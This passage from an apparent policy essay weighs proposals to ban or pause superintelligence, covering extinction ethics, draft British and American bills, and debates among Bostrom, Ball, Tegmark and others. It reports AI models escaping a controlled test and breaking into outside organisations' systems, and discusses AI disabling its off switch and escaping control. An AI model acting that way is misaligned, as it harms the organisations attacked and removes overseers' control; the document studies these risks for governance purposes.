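Armitage's premises seem to support a halt, though. In *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025), a shorter version for family doctors, he wrote that a superintelligence would almost certainly disable its own off switch. If so, rules that took effect only once it existed would come too late. He also described the AI of 2025 as narrow and unable to carry knowledge from one domain to another. That was already doubtful for the language models of the time, and it is wrong for systems that write software and prove theorems.

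### Why extinction would be wrong

The doctors did not explain why human extinction would be bad, though the answer affects how much people should give up to prevent it and whether a halt should ever end.

The philosopher Émile Torres set out the possible answers in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of dying out from the state of no longer existing, and sorts theories by what they make of each:

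- On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened.
- On **further-loss views**, the absence of people is bad as well, because it means no more happiness, art or science, or because it leaves humanity's projects unfinished.
- On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without people would be better than one with them, because it would contain less suffering or less damage to nature. Nearly everyone who thinks this still opposes killing anybody to bring it about.

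All three groups, apart from a fringe of the third, therefore condemn a machine that kills everyone. Torres accepts a qualified equivalence view and adds that the last generation might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because its members would know that nothing would survive them.

The views differ on how small a risk of extinction would justify a halt. To take an invented figure, suppose a halt delayed medical advances and ten million people died as a result. On an equivalence view, extinction would mean about eight billion early deaths, so the halt would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. Someone who counted each of those lives as a loss would accept the halt if it lowered the chance of extinction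 by more than one in 50 million.

Nobody can estimate risks that small, so on this kind of further-loss view almost any story about extinction could justify stopping research. The equivalence view is a safer basis for the doctors' case and is probably sufficient. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next century. If extinction were that likely, a halt would need to remove only a little over one per cent of the danger to be worth ten million lives.

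Further-loss views also give some people a reason to want the halt to end. Transhumanists count the posthuman future among the things that extinction would destroy, and a permanent ban on superintelligence might destroy much of it too. Some also define humanity so broadly that it includes its non-biological descendants. Under that definition, which is surely not the one the doctors had in mind, a machine that killed everyone and took their place might not have caused "human extinction".

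None of this shows that a halt is needed. Torres is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, and the article is about what would be wrong with that outcome.

Murilo Vilaça, a philosopher at the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, replied sharply in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026). Vilaça objected that Torres had accused bioethicists of neglecting the subject without properly reviewing what they had written. A Google Scholar search for superintelligence and "theoretical framework" gave 259 results. That number proves little, since most of those texts may be about something else, but checking them was Torres's responsibility.

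Vilaça also complained that Torres had unfairly applied the label "digital eugenics" to an article Vilaça had co-written. By Vilaça's account, the article was about how to preserve something of human value if extinction were already certain, and it did not recommend replacing anyone.

Vilaça's other objection, which matters more for a moratorium, is that people can worry about only so much, so a vivid threat may distract them from a likelier one. With Nicholas Agar, the philosopher who argued against creating post-persons, Vilaça had described superintelligence as a "charismatic" threat, one that attracts attention because it is exciting to imagine. Vilaça wanted people to divide their attention according to evidence.

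### From an open letter to criminal law

In 2023 the doctors joined a campaign that was already under way. That March the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The leading companies did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

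The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement set conditions instead of a fixed end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, goes further. It wants an enforced worldwide moratorium "for as long as necessary" and names no condition for ending it.

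In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, after a misunderstanding with a contractor left them connected to the internet. These incidents are far from extinction, but they are real cases of AI doing damage outside its makers' control, and they make the threat less imaginary than Vilaça suggested.

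On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such bans, wrote the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes Sobel telling the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knew how to keep such a system under human control.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power to overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have its models destroyed. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

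The draft would also restrict earlier stages of the work. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. Automating AI research would be a crime in itself, with the same maximum sentence as building a superintelligence. This clause would stop Good's loop, and it would restrict work already under way at the leading laboratories, where AI does a growing share of the research.

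However, the draft counts research as automated only if no person has specified or approved the machine's aims and methods before each important stage. A company could therefore let AI do nearly all the work and stay outside the definition by having an employee approve each stage in advance. For dangerous skills such as hacking, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for research.

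The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could send in inspectors or order a company to suspend work. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could also order a company that had broken no rule to suspend work for up to six months at a time.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The Commons set its second reading for 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without government help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further.

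In the United States, Sanders and Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the sponsors' statement, which RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) quotes to attack it. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to review them. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that figure, so the threshold would be close to the one proposed in the 2023 letter. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison.

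Both versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were in committee in November 2026. The Democrats won both chambers that month, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any version that Congress passed.

The table compares these proposals with the treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted in 2002 to protect the human species.

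| Proposal | Forbidden act | Condition for lifting | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species treaty, 2002 | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo | None | Member countries, by amending the treaty | National courts, while a monitoring body names violators |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months have passed | The laboratories | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse |
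| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sobel bill, 2026 (ControlAI's draft) | Developing or running superintelligence, and automating AI research | None | Parliament, by repealing the law | The Home Secretary and the courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence, and for now training above 10^25 operations | None for the ban; working federal safety rules and reviews for the pause | Congress for the ban, the new department for the pause | Federal courts |

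The British bill is most like the treaty, because under both, people who wanted to go ahead would first have to get the law changed, without knowing what evidence would be enough. The American pause is more like the conditional ban on cloning that the National Academy of Sciences recommended in 2002, because a named body can end it.

### Could scientists ever agree?

Scientists sometimes reach a consensus that something new is safe before it exists. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could rule this out because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

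AI researchers have no such natural record, and no theory for predicting how a much more capable model will behave. They can test methods of control on current models, but much of the disagreement is about whether the results would apply to a superintelligence. It may be impossible to settle this without building one.

The Statement's narrow prohibition would let developers keep building weaker systems, and scientists might slowly gain confidence in safeguards that kept working as models improved. The American pause would cut off much of that evidence, because researchers could study new models only up to about the 2023 level. However, developers who are free to keep building stronger models may cross into superintelligence without noticing.

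A "broad" consensus has to mean less than a unanimous one, or a single dissenter could keep the prohibition going for ever. But even if it meant agreement among 90 per cent of the relevant scientists, a little over a tenth of them could prevent consensus, and at present they probably would. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95 per cent.

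A veto of this kind is easier to defend for extinction than for most other risks, because extinction cannot be undone if the dissenters turn out to be right. A bigger problem is that the Statement makes no one responsible for counting expert opinion, so each side could choose its own experts and announce that the condition had or had not been met. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI own shares in the companies that make it, but a panel without them would lack much of the expertise.

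The precautionary principle does not settle how much agreement to require. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the mild version of the principle found in the Rio Declaration. Their critic agreed that AI evolving by itself would be dangerous but thought it was further off than they did. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten humanity's existence.

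Both arguments support acting before scientists agree. The Statement is stricter, because under it the lack of agreement is enough to forbid the research. Someone could accept the Rio Declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures, and still think that testing and inspection would be more cost-effective than a ban.

The American pause has the opposite weakness, because its condition could be met too easily. An administration that disliked the pause could publish a few thin safety rules and end it within weeks. The doctors' phrase "properly regulated" has the same problem, since a government keen on AI might think its regulation is already proper. A better condition would probably name the body that decides and the tests a system must pass, but that is difficult while nobody knows what the right tests are.

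### Does a halt help those who ignore it?

Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban on automation would only ensure that somebody else developed it first. RedState makes the same objection to the American bill and asks who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the Senate has no authority in other countries, such as Papua New Guinea.

The campaigners agree that national laws are not enough. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* quotes ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, as saying that only agreements between countries can deal with superintelligence built elsewhere. Both bills would therefore commit the government to seeking a treaty. Under ControlAI's draft, ministers would meet at least every six months as part of this effort, and the treaty should provide for inspections and ways to induce other countries to join.

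But the British ban would begin three months after the bill became law, even if no other country had agreed to anything, and it would not cover work done wholly abroad. Britain might lose some laboratories, notably parts of London-based Google DeepMind. The United States would risk far more by stopping alone, because Amodei estimates that a one-year halt could erase its lead over China.

A law could avoid this by taking effect only when certain other countries had joined. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, for example, cannot take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it. Several never have, so the treaty is still not in force.

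A country gains by ignoring a halt only if it can control what it builds. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one loses along with everyone else, and a government that understood this would stop without being forced to. Governments disagree about how likely such a loss of control is, and the least worried one may decide the outcome for the rest by building a superintelligence.

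Suppose a government counts winning the race as a gain of 1 and losing control as a loss of 9. If it puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent, it expects to lose by building, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, it expects to gain, since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. It breaks even at 10 per cent. Nine governments with estimates above 10 per cent could all stop, and a tenth with a lower estimate would still go on. Its incentive might grow, because it would have no competitors.

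The countries that sign a treaty therefore have to persuade that last government, threaten it or deny it the computing power. In an article for the broadcaster LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that the United States and its allies should "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligent AI anywhere. Deterring a country like China would itself be dangerous, particularly if its leaders believed the ban was a trick to keep them behind.

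The two governments with bills before them differ widely on how to control AI. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI building better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants an international agreement to keep people in control. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

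### Halting and pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which do not yet fully exist, more than for a slowdown on any particular date. In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and the heads of other leading laboratories supported him. He later outlined a law that would include waiting periods between models.

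Miotti's view that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction is too strong. Waiting a year to build something that nobody can control helps only if somebody learns to control it during that year, but somebody might, and the advocates of pacing are relying on that. They also hope people will use the time to notice problems in weaker models. Miotti's objection is much more convincing if control is decades away, because no company is proposing to wait that long.

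Pacing and halting differ most when the evidence is unclear. If evaluators examined a new model for three months and still could not tell whether it would be safe to let it design its successor, a pacing law would probably allow the company to go on once the waiting period ended, unless officials could point to a specific danger. Under a halt of the kind in the Statement, a company on the verge of superintelligence would have to stop, for years if necessary, until scientists agreed that it could proceed. Since most of the evidence about superintelligence is unclear, this difference would decide a large share of cases.

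Laboratory heads have an obvious interest in the milder rule. But a rule that companies accept is easier to pass, and officials who had seen it applied to several models would know more about what a halt should require.

A committee of MPs has proposed something between pacing research and banning it. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British law. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the proposed remedy as a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, require independent checks of companies' safety claims and block a model's release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the government's AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence. Research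 would continue by default, but the regulator could stop a particular project without waiting for Parliament to ban the whole field.

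## The case for letting research go on

Most opponents of early limits want research to continue by default, as it would under the MPs' proposed regulator, and some would cut back existing oversight. Their most concrete argument is that delaying research causes deaths.

### What a year's delay costs

In August 2015 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way" in a Boston Globe article, *The moral imperative for bioethics*. Scientists had recently begun to use CRISPR, a precise method of editing genes, and some people were calling for moratoriums. Pinker cited an estimate that the world lost 2.5 billion years of life and health to disease in 2010, far more than to crime and war. The loss per person, adjusted for age, had fallen by 35 per cent in two decades, partly because of better drugs and surgery. He wrote that delaying an effective treatment by even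 a year could mean death or disability for millions.

Pinker thought bioethicists could offer little to justify this loss, because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. When he was a child, people expected domed cities and robot maids by 2000, and hardly anyone foresaw social media. Critics had also condemned vaccination, anaesthesia and IVF when they were new. He accepted the existing safeguards for patients and research subjects, but he wanted society to deal with other harms as they arose rather than delay research over "speculative harms in the distant future".

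However, Pinker made a long-range prediction of his own, that biomedical advances will always be incremental because the body's feedback systems compensate for any intervention. This argument is a good reason to expect slow progress against Alzheimer's disease, but it is much less reassuring about an engineered virus, which only has to do damage, and it does not apply to software. He also thought parents were far from being able to give their children genes for talent. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, though he had been trying to make them resistant to HIV.

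Many bioethicists disagreed with Pinker, according to Nature News' *Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good* (2015), but some partly agreed with him. Fernandez Lynch (2015), in *Pinker on the Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, called his slogan too broad but asked why new advances should not be welcome unless there was strong reason to worry. Julian Savulescu, who had earlier warned about cognitive enhancement, complained that ethics committees obstruct good research and fail to prevent deaths in bad research. In the Oxford Martin School's *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?*, he imagined a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, so that delaying a cure by a year would mean another 100,000 deaths.

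Savulescu's calculation is correct if the cure works. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, which would make the treatment kill 50,000 more people a year than it saves, and that a year of testing would reveal the flaw. An ordinary drug does most of its damage while doctors are prescribing it, so withdrawing it after a bad first year would stop most of the harm. But a vaccine designed to spread from person to person might go on killing for forty years. The table shows how many lives releasing the treatment now would save or lose, compared with testing it first.

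| Treatment | No flaw (90% chance) | Flaw (10% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors can withdraw it after a year | +100,000 | −50,000 | +85,000 |
| Nobody can withdraw it for forty years | +100,000 | −2,000,000 | −110,000 |

Both rows have the same chance of a flaw and the same yearly harm. With these numbers, immediate release is better only if somebody can stop the harm within 18 years. Pinker's argument is therefore strong for most medicines but weak for things that multiply, which are what alarmed Bill Joy. If the flaw caused extinction, the harm would be permanent.

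### The same sum for superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, points out that ordinary deaths are irreversible too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he writes that 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will soon die without it.

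His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below one in three.

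Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to build superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but patients die in the meantime. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is no more than a few years. He often favors moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because researchers should learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Longer waits make sense if the danger is great and research reduces it slowly. If the danger is extreme and research hardly helps, the best choice in his model is never to go ahead.

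These results depend on counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom says so, and notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and future generations count. The comparison with surgery also has a problem with consent, because a patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be accepting it for eight billion people. Their interests differ, as Bostrom acknowledges, because someone who is old or ill has more to gain from haste than someone who is young and healthy.

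A critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to cite its calculation in support of a vague idea that acceleration is good, even though the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complex view and would not endorse that part by itself. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

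### Is research a duty?

If delaying research leads to deaths, the people who cause the delay may be partly responsible for them. John Harris argued something similar in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005), where he held that people have an obligation to support medical research and sometimes to take part in it. He later attacked Persson and Savulescu's warning about cognitive enhancement.

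Harris argued that people who could reasonably prevent serious harm and choose not to are responsible for it, and that medical research is often the only way to prevent it. He also argued that research is a shared enterprise from which nearly everyone alive has benefited, so those who accept vaccines and antibiotics but contribute nothing are free riders. He compared taking part in a drug trial to jury service, which takes people's time for the public good and which they may not simply refuse.

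Harris objected to what he called the precautionary approach because it treats dangers as more likely and more serious than benefits. He also objected to a clause in the Declaration of Helsinki that puts the well-being of research subjects before the interests of science and society. He thought "society" was a misleading word for the people whose interests come second, since they include sick people who are just as vulnerable as the subjects. He accepted that the abuses at Tuskegee had given people good reason to be suspicious of medical research, but thought the suspicion had gone too far.

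*Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* replies that Harris had shown only an imperfect duty, like the duty to give to charity, which leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. More importantly for early limits, his first reason can count against research as well as for it. A minister who bans a useful line of research may share responsibility for the patients who die, but so may a minister who allows a project that kills people. Harris also limited the duty to well-designed research whose benefits justify its burdens. Judging this requires a fair assessment of benefits and dangers, which some projects might fail.

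### The right to science

People can also defend research without showing that it will do any good. In a liberal society, people do not usually have to justify what they want to do, and those who want to forbid it have to give a reason. The drafters of the species treaty wanted the opposite rule for cloning and heritable editing.

This freedom has some support in international law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs, and gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress. Boggio (2024), in *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science*, analysed this right and found 21 separate rights in four groups. An opponent of early limits could cite some of them, such as the freedom to investigate and to publish, but the list also includes a right to the "responsible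 monitoring and anticipation of impacts".

Boggio, a legal scholar at Bryant University, derives three kinds of duty from this. Scientists have to consider the harm their work might do. Governments have to look ahead for possible benefits and harms, and involve the public in doing so. He relies heavily on General Comment 25, a 2020 document in which the UN committee responsible for the covenant explained what Article 15 requires. The committee wants governments to expand the benefits of new technologies while reducing their risks. It also describes a right of the public to help control the risks of particular kinds of research.

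A scientist could therefore invoke the right to science against a ban, and a citizen could invoke it against a government that never looked into the dangers. The right is easier to reconcile with prior review than with prohibition, because a government can anticipate harm by commissioning studies and holding hearings without stopping research. It may have little effect in practice. Boggio admits that the authority of General Comment 25 depends on whether governments come to accept its interpretation of the right, and the United States has signed but never ratified the covenant.

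The philosopher Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, sees nothing shameful in being dissatisfied with human nature and wanting to improve it. People usually defend free choice on the ground that adults know their own interests, but a radically enhanced person might have quite different values from the person who chose the enhancement. Blackford thinks people have to decide by the values they hold now, though he finds some reason to proceed in small steps.

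### What James Hughes wanted

James Hughes, a bioethicist and sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was between the two sides. He was a transhumanist who looked forward to a good Singularity, but in September 2007 he told a conference of enthusiasts in San Francisco that they had to engage with public policy. In the talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he mocked the idea that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would solve the world's problems. People who feared nuclear war had worked on arms control and diplomacy, and he wanted people who feared AI to do the same.

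Hughes thought AGI was likely, dangerous and probably very alien. His family had kept a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt that he was communicating with it, although it shared much of his DNA. He thought designers should try to give machines an ability to recognise and relate to human feelings, but he did not trust this as a safeguard because a machine might later edit its own motives. He therefore proposed several public measures:

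- **Monitoring.** Governments and security companies already tracked computer viruses, and he wanted them to detect and counter machine intelligence with a will of its own. His example was the Storm Worm, a program that had infected up to two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to examine it.
- **International agreements.** He pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which 40 countries restricted trade in weapons and in some software and supercomputers. He also wanted money for ethics research and noted that the Human Genome Project had set aside 5 per cent of its funding for such work.
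- **Licences.** Anyone who wanted to use an AI system as dangerous as a car would need a licence. He suggested that perhaps only governments should own systems as destructive as nuclear weapons.
- **Human enhancement.** He wanted people to pursue it "aggressively" so that they could compete with machines and keep some control over them.

He also wanted everyone to get a share of the income from automation, and machine minds to have rights if they could understand and meet the obligations of a democracy.

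Hughes was tentative about bans. He said there was perhaps "some kind of technology that we need to talk about banning", and that delaying the Singularity might sometimes be better than dying. He did not name anything he would ban or refuse to ban. He came closest to protecting enhancement, which he considered part of the defence. He did not ask for AGI research to stop or for a committee to approve it in advance. Most of his rules apply to what people own and use, so a laboratory could have kept developing AGI until it had something that needed a licence.

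Hughes noticed a problem with his monitoring plan. The police would probably need their own AI to catch a dangerous one, and it would have to be powerful enough for the job without escaping their control. He compared the police to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield.

### The case against banning superintelligence

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. That November he debated it with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the statement. Liron Shapira hosted the debate and published it as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

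Ball's first worry was that a ban would stop systems that people want. He imagined a model that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better at law and programming than any human. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026, and the proofs harmed nobody. But the same general-purpose systems have become much better at breaking into computers, so legislators cannot easily ban systems that can do this without also banning those that can do advanced mathematics.

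Ball also thought a ban would lead to a monopoly. In his view, nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a government would have to exempt some approved group to do the research. That group alone would then have the most powerful technology in the world. Ball feared tyranny more than losing a race with China, and he thought a licensing system would make tyranny more likely.

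He also objected that, over time, unions and professions would use an approval system to block models that threatened their jobs. He said the FDA's methods suit drugs that work in much the same way for large groups of patients, although many diseases need treatment tailored to the individual. Those methods are hard to change because companies and researchers have built their businesses around them.

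Ball wanted standards to develop from experience. Companies would release their models, courts would make them pay for harm, and governments would eventually write the lessons into law. Meanwhile, officials could watch the points where AI can affect the physical world. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests for parts of dangerous viruses. He conceded that lawsuits are a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

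Some opponents of the ban think stronger AI is the best protection. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that only a good superintelligence can defend people against a bad one. This assumes that the defenders can control their own superintelligence, which supporters of the ban doubt. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI would advance in one sudden leap when the pause ended and people would have no experience of the stages in between.

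### Reforming institutions instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan share Ball's interest in practical defences but place more emphasis on changing institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt than on what machines can do.

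Kapoor and his co-authors criticise two groups. Many heads of AI companies think superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, which is why those critics rely mainly on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to fit AI around them. With new medicines, an enthusiast may forget that clinical trials take years, while a sceptic may point this out and consider the matter closed. Kapoor and his co-authors, who give this example, would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less reliable.

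They also want society to become better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Examples include screening DNA orders and quickly fixing newly found software flaws. These measures help whether a danger comes from a superintelligence, a much weaker model or a person with no AI, so a government can start on them without settling when superintelligence will arrive.

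Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, so their position does not rule out every early limit. It is weakest on harms from which nobody recovers, though they have some evidence that such harms are not imminent. When they gave AI agents open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, although AI had made rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They plan to repeat the test with better models, and a success would remove one of their reasons for expecting gradual change.

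*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. The reply suggests that the essay was popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and on making AI safe.

### When one mistake is too many

Tegmark agreed with Ball that people have usually learned to control technology by making mistakes. Governments introduced seat belts and speed limits after many people had died in cars. But he argued that this stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable. Nobody proposes to sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulate them after the first war. When Ball said that the courts could deal with a company whose AI did harm, Tegmark replied that the company would have nobody to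 pay if everyone were extinct.

Ball doubted that a leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did to unborn children. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but it actually harmed about 10,000 worldwide and very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it. The correct history supports his argument better, since a rule that made the company prove safety first protected Americans from a danger that nobody had yet identified.

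Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI without regulation at more than 90 per cent. Even someone who shared Ball's estimate would want to know whether small failures were likely to come before a large one, because trial and error depends on learning from small failures.

The break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did limited damage and led Anthropic to discover similar problems in its own tests. Ball would expect people to learn this way. This works as long as people can correct a mistake before the technology has changed too much for the lesson to apply. If a government needs a year to respond to a failure and a new generation of AI appears every six months, the rule arrives two generations late. If AI designs its successors without human help and a new generation appears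 every month, the rule arrives twelve generations late.

Ball answered such worries by arguing that all general-purpose technologies help to improve themselves. People use iron tools to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and the process has never run out of control. Tegmark said people had always been part of those loops and had kept them slow. He compared a loop without people to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, in which one splitting atom sets off two, then four, then eight.

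Tegmark's reply is a stronger argument for limiting fully automated AI research than for stopping research that people still direct. It also leaves room for compromise. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case before launch that its system will not overthrow the government. Ball was open to asking laboratories for guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details.

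## The case for dealing with present harms first

Some bioethicists who want AI regulated think debates about how to govern superintelligence, such as Ball and Tegmark's, already get too much attention. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that fear of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Nancy Jecker teaches bioethics at the University of Washington, and one of her co-authors, Vardit Ravitsky, is president of the Hastings Center. The paper's title alludes to a Buddhist tale in which a hare takes a falling fruit as a sign that the world is ending. The hare starts a stampede, and a lion calms the animals before they run into the sea.

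### Who is afraid, and of what

Jecker and colleagues list five present harms: biased algorithms, invented facts, the displacement of human artists and writers, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Medical researchers found that GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Other people lose out because AI developers have no data about them. An average American household can produce a data point every six seconds, while one in Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lack internet access, produces none.

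The bioethicists want a "just transition", in which societies share AI's benefits and harms fairly as they come to depend on it. In a companion article, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) call for "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and want communities that AI has harmed to help find remedies.

Jecker and her colleagues partly blame technology executives for the rush to focus on doomsday scenarios. These executives profit from AI, so they have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about its ethics. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker adds that most people in the industry need not worry about being denied a job, a bank loan or parole because of a biased algorithm.

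They also blame longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so a longtermist can justify spending money on preventing extinction instead of on malaria nets. *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary on their paper, calls this "a nifty trick", because uncertain benefits to a limitless number of people will outweigh any concrete harm to people now.

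These criticisms do not apply to everyone who fears extinction. Jecker and colleagues argue that nobody wrongs people who never come to exist, but the doctors who called for a moratorium could base their case on harm to people alive now. The charge of self-interest also applies more to a chief executive than to these doctors.

Jecker and colleagues think it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant microbes, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence. A government could remove the inconsistency by doing more about the other threats. Their assumption is also open to dispute. Toby Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, though neither their assumption nor his estimates can be checked very well.

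### What regulators would do

Jecker and colleagues offer regulators less detail than Jordan did. They ask for "robust governance" of present harms, with special attention to disadvantaged groups. They write that if people do not want books, songs and paintings to be mostly AI-made, society must require transparency about who or what made them. They also quote a call to assess tools like GPT-4 for bias before hospitals adopt them. Such an assessment would be a form of prior review, but it would cover the use of a product, not the research behind it.

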